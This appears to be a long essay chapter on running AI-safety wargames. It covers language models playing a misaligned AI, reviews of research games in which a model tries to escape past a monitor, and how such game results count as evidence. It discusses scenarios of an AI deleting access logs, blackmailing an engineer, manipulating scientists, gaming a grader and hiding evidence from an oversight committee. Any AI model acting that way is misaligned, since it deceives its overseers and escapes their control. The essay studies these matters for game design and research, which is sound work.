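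A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposed using an online crowd, which would provide far more thinking than a team. With 100 independent contributors, each with a 5% chance of finding a winning plan, the chance that someone finds one is over 99%. But the crowd also has to recognise that plan. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two plans, the majority chooses correctly about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A crowd that has seen the same films might therefore choose a film villain's plan over a better one almost every time.

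Organisers can get many of the benefits of a crowd by collecting its ideas before the game and letting a small team choose among them, which also keeps the final plan secret. During play, organisers could use a smaller crowd to represent the AI's copies. Ten volunteers might each play one copy of Halden, see only that copy's work, and coordinate through written messages that the safety chief can search for.

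## Language models as the AI player

Organisers who can't find ten volunteers to play ten copies of Halden could give all ten parts to a language model. A model answers in seconds, doesn't get tired and costs little. But it is still playing a part and brings its own habits to the game, so being an AI doesn't necessarily make it better suited to the role than a human.

### Putting a model in the role

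A language model responds to text with more text, so the organisers have to write down everything its character needs to know. They send the model a prompt that contains Halden's brief, a record of what Halden has seen so far, the latest news and a format for its orders, for example one public action and up to two secret ones. The model replies with its orders, an umpire (human or model) decides what happens, and the software adds the result to the record for the next turn. The model has no other memory of the game, so if the record omits a promise that Halden made to the president in turn 2, the model can't take that promise into account in turn 5.

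*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software that runs games in this way. Hogan and Brennen built it at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Each player's prompt combines the record, a description of the character and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" All the players can share one record, or each can have an incomplete one. Halden's record could therefore include the engineers' email but not a conversation in the car park.

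Snow Globe can also combine several players into a team. The software prompts each member for a plan, then prompts the leader to merge the plans into one. Ten copies of Halden could play as one of these teams, and any copy that the safety chief cuts off would leave the team and get its own record.

When a model is the umpire, it receives everyone's plans and combines them into a story of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce plausible events that no player had ordered. At worst, the model repeated itself from turn to turn or made up players' plans. Invented plans are a serious fault in a game with a misaligned AI. If the umpire makes up a cyberattack, the human players will probably blame Halden, and Halden's player will find the attack in the record and may continue it. A person should compare the story with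 the order sheets before the players see it.

People can play any role in Snow Globe, including the umpire. A web page shows them the same text that the model would receive, and they type their answer. Organisers could give Halden's brief to a person in one session and a model in the next, and compare the two.

Hogan and Brennen tested whether a character's description affects play by inventing a dispute between two fictional countries, each led by a language model. A "dove" leader was described as wanting to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" as putting the national interest first, even if that meant war. Two doves ended up in armed conflict in 1 of 20 runs, a dove and a hawk in 4, and two hawks in 14. Chance could easily explain the difference between 1 and 4, but not as easily the difference between 1 and 14. Each run had only one move, so the test doesn't show whether a model stays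 in character through a long game.

The CIA later worked with In-Q-Tel on games that used Snow Globe, though mainly to study models as assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people planned a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each chose an AI assistant with a temperament such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so some players apparently did not answer. The team was also evaluating its own software.

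Still, a person playing Halden could use a model in the same way. The model might propose five plans each turn, and the person would pick the one that best fits the brief. The player would get more ideas and could still explain the choice afterwards. The organisers should limit the length of the model's answers, because long ones overwhelmed or discouraged some users of the CIA's assistants. The same limit makes sense when a model plays Halden, since a president with fifteen minutes for all of a turn's conversations can't read a thousand words of advice.

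### The online game that has not appeared

In 2025, the AI Futures Project advertised for a developer to build an online version of its exercise that might eventually reach millions of people. Language models could play the other characters, so nobody would need to facilitate. The project expected this version to look and feel very different from a session around a table.

The online game seems not to have come out. In July 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) announced a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, but it did not mention the game. The team had spent most of the previous year on the scenario and had not decided what to do next.

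Such a game would be harder to run well than Snow Globe's short tests. If one person plays the president and models play everyone else, nobody is there to notice that the umpire has made up an attack or that the AI is no longer acting on its goal. The developers would also have to keep the characters' records separate, because a single model writing lines for both Halden and the safety chief would have access to what each is hiding, as would one person playing every AI in the game.

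### A game about an AI's escape

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one by having language models play every part in a game about a misaligned AI. One model played the AI at OpenMind, a fictional company close to building AGI, with instructions to gain trust and try to escape. A second model played a monitor that had to prevent the escape. A third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the game and acted as umpire.

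Each game had five steps, each representing a month. The AI and the monitor each sent the narrator a list of five actions. The narrator combined the lists into one account of the month, then told each side what had happened from that side's point of view. After the fifth step, the narrator decided whether the AI had escaped. Every pair of models played 50 games.

The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. If the monitor's rating is *M* and the AI's is *A*, the monitor's chance is 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *M*)/400)). A monitor has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal and a 24% chance if it is rated 200 points below the AI. The researchers gave each model one rating as a monitor and another as an escaping AI. They compared both with the model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena,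 a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

More capable models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping. Engels and colleagues suggest that the models' strategies may have been too similar for the stronger ones to win more often. Another possible reason is that the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may not have distinguished brilliant escape plans from ordinary ones, which would have left a more capable AI player no way to benefit from better plans. The researchers tried limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but neither changed the results much.

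The paper also estimates a 9.4% success rate in this game for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link must hold, so two links with a 50% chance each would give 25% overall. The estimate assumes the best number of links and a final AI whose general rating is 400 points above the first monitor's. The researchers calculated it from lines fitted to the ratings, and no model played through such a chain, so it is not the share of games that the monitors won.

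Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping. A model may write a clever plan for manipulating an engineer but be unable to carry it out. In addition, the models tried to deceive only because their prompts told them to. The researchers thought training models to deceive would be more realistic, but they could not do so with many of the companies' models.

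The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also generated the human characters. In 12% of the transcripts, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a stock character from a chatbot website. How easily she gave in depended on what Gemini generated as a plausible reaction. The study is therefore a controlled test of how models play this game, but it can't show how hard a real scientist would be to fool.

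### Comparing models with human experts

Nobody can check a model's portrayal of Halden against the real thing, but researchers have compared models with people in human roles. The largest comparison covered here, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now several generations old. It had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play advisers to the US president during a confrontation with Chinese boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

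Three OpenAI models each played the same game separately. A single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team and then the team's decisions. The table shows the number of actions, out of 21, for which the researchers found no significant difference between a model and the experts. It also shows how often teams that made a de-escalatory first move made an aggressive second one.

| Players | Actions without a significant difference from the experts | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
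|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The weakest model matched the experts on the most actions, as it also did in the conference version of *Human vs. Machine*, which had 107 experts and only two models. Greater ability evidently did not make the models more like people. The simulated discussions were also unrealistic, because the players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them they had to reach agreement through discussion. An organiser who wants a model to play a divided company, or rival factions of AI, should therefore use a separate prompt for each speaker.

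Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of some teams as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", but neither description made a significant difference. In Snow Globe, the dove and hawk descriptions clearly affected the results. One likely reason for the difference is that those descriptions stated a goal and what the leader would risk for it, whereas "pacifist" only describes a temperament. Another is that Snow Globe's players could do anything, while the simulated teams chose from a fixed list of actions.

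A small test in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) also suggests that goals matter. The researchers had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. They expected nuclear use because an earlier study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games between models. But when the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and the researchers don't know which difference mattered.

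For Halden, it is safest to use goals and limits in the brief rather than adjectives. "Get the highest possible score, but never break a rule that names the exact act" gives a model more guidance than "You are cunning and ruthless."

Instructions can still have odd effects. In the Taiwan game, the president's first priority was to protect the lives of American service members, and the last was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its prompt included these priorities. Organisers should test a brief several times before the session and read the orders the model produces.

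### ChatGPT as Russia

In a more recent exercise, held in November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The institute published the results in June 2026. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime, and included a penalty for escalation. The umpire checked the model's decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

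When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the incident. The NATO players disagreed over whether to press on. Some also felt pressured by how quickly the model answered, which would be useful in a game about an AI that thinks faster than people.

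The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the play coherent from turn to turn, and recognised in it Russia's habit of acting in ways it can deny. But they thought the model was too rational. It made no nuclear threats and never took a disproportionate risk out of wounded pride. Its orders were also carried out smoothly, whereas the real Russian state suffers from corruption and poor communication. The institute had given the model rules for adjusting the weights, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but the adjustments were too small to change Russia's behaviour.

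These are experts' opinions of one game, and no human team played Russia for comparison, so the judges might have criticised an experienced human player just as much. The National Security Institute also acknowledges that the model's caution may have come partly from the escalation penalty in its prompt.

A calm, methodical player with no internal conflict is poorly suited to playing Putin but might be better at playing a superintelligence. It would not play Halden well, because Halden cuts corners and invents innocent explanations. If organisers want the AI's behaviour to change sharply during a crisis, they should write an explicit trigger into the brief, such as "If anyone restricts your access to the scoring system, stop cooperating", instead of adjusting a weight by a tenth.

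ChatGPT also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. Such mistakes are harder to interpret when a model plays an AI. If Halden cites a treaty clause that doesn't exist, the president can't tell whether the character is lying or the model made a mistake. The umpire can check important facts before Halden's messages go out and announce that any remaining errors count as Halden's own.

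The experts' other main complaint was that the model rarely explained its choices. Some moves, such as proposing a UN conference on the Arctic environment, seemed to serve no particular aim. The institute recommends giving the model a definite objective, which the umpire can see, and making it record the alternatives it rejected. An order format for Halden could include both suggestions:

> Write at most 150 words. Give one public action and up to two secret actions. For each secret action, name the message or event that prompted it, the goal in your brief that it serves, and one alternative you rejected. Only the umpire will read this.

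The umpire can then send back an order that serves no goal or relies on something Halden could not know. The model's explanations are less reliable as evidence of how it reached its decision, because they can misstate its reasoning.

### Is a game without people a category error?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games in which models play only one another rest on a category error. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure. The players bring their professional habits, their fears and a sense of what their colleagues would accept, and the discussion afterwards reveals why they acted as they did. A game between models treats strategy as a search for the best move. It produces data about the models, which can't show how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

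League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that such games reveal more about models than about people. But they want to extend the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, human or not. Governments are likely to use AI for advice and may eventually let it make some decisions, so its behavior in a crisis is worth studying for its own sake.

The objection has little force against a game in which people play the president, the safety chief and the foreign minister while a model plays Halden. The organisers still learn how people respond to an AI that flatters them or hides a log. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to build richer scenarios and to help human red teams, as long as the game is still about human decisions. One drawback is that no person gets the experience of playing the AI, which Adler valued for what it taught him.

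A language model's lack of human judgement is not a fault when it plays the AI, since the character lacks it too. A person in the role has the opposite problem, mirror-imaging. But the model learned what an AI might want largely from human writing, so its Halden may combine popular ideas about AI with the model's own habits. The match is closest when the character resembles a current system, such as an agent that works around a restriction to finish its task. For a superintelligence with goals that nobody has thought of, any portrayal, by a model or a person, is a guess.

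Drawing conclusions about people from games in which models also play the humans repeats the category error. In the OpenMind game, it makes sense for a model to play the monitor, because a real company might use one in that role. But if a model playing the scientist Dr. Anya Sharma hands over a password, the organisers learn only what a language model predicts a scientist would do.

### Refusals and softened villains

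Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model may treat a request to play a villain as harmful. Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the OpenMind game because it refused to play. Their ratings therefore cover only models willing to play an escaping AI, and these may also differ from unwilling models in other behaviour.

An occasional refusal can spoil a session. If a model refuses on 5% of turns, it has a 34% chance of refusing at least once in eight turns. The other players may also mistake the model's refusal for a strategic move by the AI character. If Halden writes "I can't assist with that", the chief executive might call a crisis meeting over it. The prompt should tell the model to begin any refusal of its own with "Out of character" and send it only to the umpire. Someone who has read the brief can then take over for the turn.

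Organisers can also make refusals less likely by asking for less detail. The umpire needs to know that Halden wants to break into a supplier's network, why, and roughly how. Whether it can depends on the capability level, so the model doesn't need to write working attack code. This also keeps dangerous instructions out of the transcript.

A model that accepts the villain's role but plays it too gently is harder to notice than one that refuses. In early tests of Snow Globe, Brennan and colleagues saw a small model, Mistral 7B, drift towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't suit its character. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. If Halden keeps proposing a frank discussion with the safety chief, the human players may conclude that a misaligned AI would be easy to manage.

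Organisers can check for softening by having the model write ten sheets of secret orders before the session. A coin toss decides whether it gets the misaligned brief or an aligned one for each sheet. Someone who knows both briefs then tries to identify which one produced each sheet. Random guessing would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the misalignment shows. The test has to use the secret orders because a deceptive AI's public statements should look much like an honest one's.

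### Plots learned from fiction

A model may also go to the other extreme and play a film villain, as Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios suggests. A human player may know the same films but can tell the organisers in the discussion afterwards where an idea came from.

Models fall back on familiar plots in other subjects too. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The researchers call this reciting rather than reasoning. They propose starting from an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find when a model stops following history.

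The same idea works for an AI character. Suppose one version of the brief says that Lowmere will never switch Halden off and that Halden already has all the computing power it could use. If the model still has Halden send copies of itself abroad in turn 2, it is probably following a familiar plot, since nothing in the brief gives Halden a reason to flee. The organisers can then rewrite the brief or try another model.

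Panda and Reddie offer a similar explanation for nuclear escalation in games between models. The best-known books on nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, while little has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons. Models may therefore have learned a more warlike view than officials hold in private. League and Dawson suspect that the games' objectives cause the escalation instead, and nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the two explanations.

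This matters for games about AI because writing about AI is unbalanced in a similar way. Stories in which an AI accepts correction and continues its work are rare, since they make dull reading. A model with an aligned brief may need more help than one with a misaligned brief, such as an example of Halden objecting openly to an order and then obeying it.

### When the player knows it is a game

A model that receives a brief, a turn number and an order format has strong reason to think it is in a game. Human players also know they are in a game, and this may make both the model and the humans bolder. Organisers might be tempted to disguise the game as real work so that the model acts more naturally.

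A model can badly misjudge what is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 2026 when it took real systems for a simulation. A model might also suspect that a disguised game is a test and behave well for that reason. Nobody could then tell whether it was playing Halden, trying to pass the test or behaving as it would in real work. It is better to tell the model that it is playing a game and to interpret the results as play.

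The Mythos case is also a reason to give a language-model player no tools. The player should send text to the umpire, who changes only the story, so that an order to break into a ministry can't lead to a real break-in.

A model that knows it is in a game may also try to give the organisers what they seem to want, much as o3 adapted to what it believed its grader rewarded. If the prompt begins "This is a study of AI takeover", the model may attempt a takeover because it thinks one is expected. Organisers can test for this by running the same brief with two introductions, one about AI takeover and the other about decision-making in government. If Halden seizes the data centre only after the first, the introduction is affecting the result and should be more neutral.

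### Whose misalignment is it?

Suppose a model playing Halden threatens to expose an engineer's affair. If the brief made blackmail the sensible move, the model was doing its job as a player, but someone who sees only the transcript could easily report that the model itself tends to blackmail people. It would also be a mistake to treat a gentle Halden as proof that the model is safe.

Organisers can find out how much the brief contributes by changing only the brief between runs. If Halden deletes the access logs in 9 of 10 runs with a misaligned brief and in 1 of 10 with an aligned one, the brief explains most of the difference. If it deletes them in 9 and 8 runs, something other than the brief is the cause. The scenario might make deletion look like routine maintenance, or the model might tend to hide evidence of its actions. If a second model deletes the logs as often as the first did under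 both briefs, the scenario is the more likely cause.

A habit that appears under every brief is still only evidence of how the model writes orders in a game. To find out what the model does when it isn't playing a character, researchers have to give it a task without a role, as they did when they asked o3 to finish a programming job without breaking a promise. They can use the game to choose which tasks to try. If Halden deletes the logs whatever its brief contains, the next step is to give the same model ordinary maintenance work on a sealed test computer and check whether it deletes the logs there too.

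## What the results of such games are evidence of

Suppose Halden deletes the access logs in a game, nobody notices, and Halden controls Lowmere by the last turn. The safety chief could treat this as a lesson, a gap to close, proof that the company's shutdown plan fails, or a sign of what is coming. How justified each reading is depends on what the person playing Halden got right.

Organisers run crisis games to teach the players, to find options that people have overlooked, to test a plan, or to forecast. A session that serves one purpose well may be nearly useless for another, so it helps to state the purpose beforehand. When ChatGPT played Russia in a game run by the National Security Institute, the institute stated that it wanted to find out whether a model could act as a credible adversary, and that the game was not meant to train the attachés or evaluate NATO's decisions. The attachés'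 disagreement over the drilling platform is therefore poor evidence of how NATO would behave.

### What each use requires of the AI player

In a teaching game, the AI player must behave in a way that teaches the others something true. If the lesson is that a system can pass its safety tests and still have the wrong goals, Halden must look trustworthy, unlike a film villain, and leave clues that a careful player could have read. Complicated rules can also spoil the lesson. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes two problems with rigid teaching games: the scenario becomes too abstract to resemble reality, and the rules take up attention that students and instructors need for the subject. A few seminars at the college recently tried a simpler tabletop exercise in which language models sped up the adjudication.

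Finding overlooked options requires less of the AI player, because one good idea is enough and people can check it afterwards. If Halden's player hides a copy in the payroll system, Lowmere's engineers can find out whether that would work, even if the player understood Halden badly. But players still miss some options, such as the precautions Agent-4 could have taken before the committee locked its memory. A reader thought of these, and they had never come up in the AI Futures Project's wargames. Writers can also miss what players have tried. Under the announcement of *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, but the Trump administration took them over in one of the forum anecdotes about the project's exercise.

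A game can test a plan only if the AI player attacks it about as well as the real system could, with powers that system might have, and the players carrying out the plan behave believably. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animal welfare, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise to examine strategies for the animal movement. It ran the original once to learn how it worked and again with a new scenario, then revised it for a game in Warsaw with four rounds in three hours. The roles it lists include governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media, but no AI. That is reasonable if the question is how companies and governments would react to a campaign. Testing a strategy of persuading AI systems to care about animals would require someone to play those systems.

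Forecasting is the most demanding use, because the AI player has to make each move about as often as a real AI would. If real AIs would bargain in nine crises out of ten and fight in one, the AI player should do roughly the same across a set of games. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they can't be inferred from role-play's success at predicting human disputes. League and Dawson describe a similar problem with nuclear wargames, where there are no records of decisions in an actual nuclear exchange to compare with the play.

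### How a result gets built in

Suppose the organisers' brief for Halden is to seek power, and their rules make it more persuasive than any human. Halden asks the president for control of the power grid. The player in the president's role hesitates, and the umpire rules that nobody could resist such an argument. If the organisers then report that the AI took over, they are repeating two assumptions they made before the first turn: that the AI would seek power and that people couldn't resist its persuasion.

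"Optimal China" had some of this character, since its AI sought power and won through a persuasive ability that the participant wasn't sure real AIs would have. One ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* relies on the same ability. In that ending, an AI called Agent-5 surpasses any group of humans at office politics. It knows what evidence would make its oversight committee stop the project, and makes sure the committee never sees any. An exercise that borrows this level of persuasion from the scenario can't also confirm that real AIs would have it. According to notes on another tabletop game about AI, its results also depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrived.

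The human players' briefs can also decide a result. In the session before "Optimal China", the United States had an unusually worried and competent government, and the humans won easily. In League and Dawson's games between language models, an order to settle the border dispute on Red's terms was enough to turn a peaceful crisis into a nuclear one.

If the game's design guarantees that the AI wins, the result still supports a conditional statement, such as "If an AI this persuasive wanted power, these officials would not have stopped it." The session may also contain details that nobody assumed, such as the turn when the safety chief stopped checking Halden's reports. To tell these details from the assumptions, organisers can ask two people who have read all the briefs, but will not play, to write down how they expect the game to end. If both predict that the AI will win and how, the organisers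 have learned little from seeing it happen. If both expected the president to refuse and she agreed, the organisers need to explain why she did.

### The games behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* lists wargames among its sources, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts. Its home page cites about 25 tabletop exercises, while the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page cites "more than a dozen" with hundreds of people. Both can be true, but a reader can't learn from either which events in the story began as a player's move, how often sessions went another way, or who played the AI.

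How much these games count as evidence depends on what they are supposed to support. The AI Futures Project gives predictive accuracy as the goal of *AI 2027*, although it also calls the task impossible. It compares the work to the US military's games about Taiwan, and thinks that describing a complete scenario helps people notice questions and connections they had missed. Twenty-five sessions can serve that purpose well. They add much less support to the forecast, because the same people wrote the scenario and developed the exercise, and their views on AI probably influenced both. The version on the project's website also starts inside the story, in April 2027, so a session that ends the way *AI 2027* does is not independent confirmation. The forecast has to depend mainly on its other sources and on how its dated predictions turn out.

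*AI 2040* also lists tabletop exercises among its sources, but its purpose is different. Kokotajlo and colleagues call Plan A, the international deal at the centre of the scenario, primarily a recommendation, but they regard the effects that follow once governments adopt it as predictions. They present the scenario as a stress test because they think most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

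The project gave an example in 2025, while writing its next scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had an AI that could program better than any human. They then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a deal didn't exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This discovery is useful and doesn't depend on anyone's portrayal of an AI.

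In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He notes that the scenario's authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman calls them honest for publishing these figures, but thinks the figures expose the central problem.

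It is still worth asking what would happen if governments did agree. But the scenario can't show that they would, and neither can a game that tells the president's player to be worried about AI. "Optimal China" came closer to testing whether they would, because the players in the American roles acted as they expected the real Americans to act, and they did not agree to a pause. Although this was only one session, it bears on Friedman's objection more directly than the easy victory in the previous game.

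### When a rehearsal becomes proof of the threat

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. The article doesn't mention anyone playing an AI.

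Five days later, Sean Lawson, who writes the newsletter *AI with Footnotes*, replied in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). He argues that the companies are repeating a script from thirty years of debate about cybersecurity. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the catastrophe unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

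Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND later used the phrase to name a series of cyber wargames, and still uses it for its exercises on artificial general intelligence. In a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that during the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

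He also suspects a commercial motive, arguing that companies can use these exercises as marketing aimed at Congress. Curi's reporting partly supports this, since it describes the planning as focused mainly on a race to educate members of Congress. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, adds that fear of technological disaster can draw attention away from other dangers. He thinks it was one reason the United States overlooked the threat from terrorists before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

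Before Lawson wrote, an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for its own exercise, saying that it informs the group's thinking and that its endings vary from session to session. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency to learn how the United States should respond to such an attack and prepare for it, which doesn't require the attack to be likely.

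This is a good defence of running such games. A hospital can rehearse a fire without expecting one, and Lawson himself agrees that planning is valuable. He and *AI 2040* quote the same remark by Eisenhower, that plans are worthless but planning is essential. But the defence doesn't justify citing the ending of a game as a reason to believe in the danger. It is also somewhat at odds with Curi's report that many leading researchers and executives do consider a major incident inevitable.

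Lawson is right that rehearsing an event doesn't make it more probable, but his argument doesn't show that the event is unlikely. One scenario that misjudged Iran is a single case, and Curi's article also describes a real attack, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Evidence of the threat has to come from incidents like that and from controlled tests of what models do. Games can then help people decide how to respond.

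### What would make the evidence better

The easiest improvement is for organisers to keep each player's brief and publish it with the capability levels and the umpire's rulings. Readers can then see which parts of the result the organisers assumed. Organisers can wait to publish until they have retired the scenario, so that future players don't learn its secrets.

Organisers can also run the same scenario with an aligned and a misaligned brief. Suppose the humans shut Halden down in four of five sessions when it is misaligned, which looks like good judgement. If they shut it down just as often when it is aligned, that would mean they were reacting to the situation and not to Halden. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar comparison. In a series of games in early 2023, CSIS gave players with at least ten years' experience in national security different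 amounts of information about how far a rival power had integrated AI, and compared how they handled the crisis.

The AI player should change as well. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one language model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. Using the same person to play Halden in every session, or the same umpire, has the same effect. Two briefs, two AI players and two umpires make eight combinations, which would take a lot of time for busy officials but is feasible for students. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lacked enough control runs, so even a partial version of this design would be better than usual.

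Finally, the debrief should reveal the AI's goals. Without that step, the players who met the aligned AI that announced its sandbagging would have left convinced that it was hostile.

Before anyone speaks in the debrief, each human player should write down how likely they think it is that the AI is misaligned and which events made them think so, because people who have just heard the answer tend to remember having suspected it. The AI player then reads the brief aloud, and the umpire goes through the secret orders turn by turn. The safety chief learns that Halden delayed the comparison, and the group can discuss whether anyone could have known. The AI player should also say which moves came from the brief and which were improvised, since a revealing mistake might have been the player's and not Halden's.

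### Two illustrations with invented results

Suppose the AI wins none of five independent runs. If its chance of winning each run is *p*, the chance of five failures is (1 − *p*)⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.45, so the AI's chance of winning could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper bound). Lowmere would need 59 runs without an AI victory to bring the bound below 5%. At four hours each, that is 236 hours of play.

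Even then, the figure would measure how often the AI wins this game, with these briefs and this way of ruling on moves, not the chance that a real AI takes over. The runs must also be independent. Five sessions with the same AI player, or with humans who have heard how the last one ended, provide less evidence than five independent sessions.

The second illustration uses the probabilities of misalignment that players write down before the debrief. The squared error is the square of the difference between a player's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI is misaligned and 0 if it is aligned. A player who gives a 70% chance of misalignment has a squared error of 0.09 if the AI is misaligned and 0.49 if it isn't. One answer is weak evidence, but the average error over many runs measures how well people can tell a misaligned AI from an aligned one, and a lower average is better. The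 table assumes that half the runs have a misaligned AI.

| What the player writes | Error when misaligned | Error when aligned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 70% when misaligned, 30% when aligned | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A player who suspects every AI equally does worse than one who always writes 50%. Only the player in the last row has noticed a difference between the two kinds of AI. Organisers can use the same score to compare groups, for example to find out whether safety chiefs who can repeat Halden's tests judge it better than those who only read its reports. The score is useful only if some of the AIs are aligned, because otherwise a player who writes 100% each time gets a perfect score without having noticed anything.
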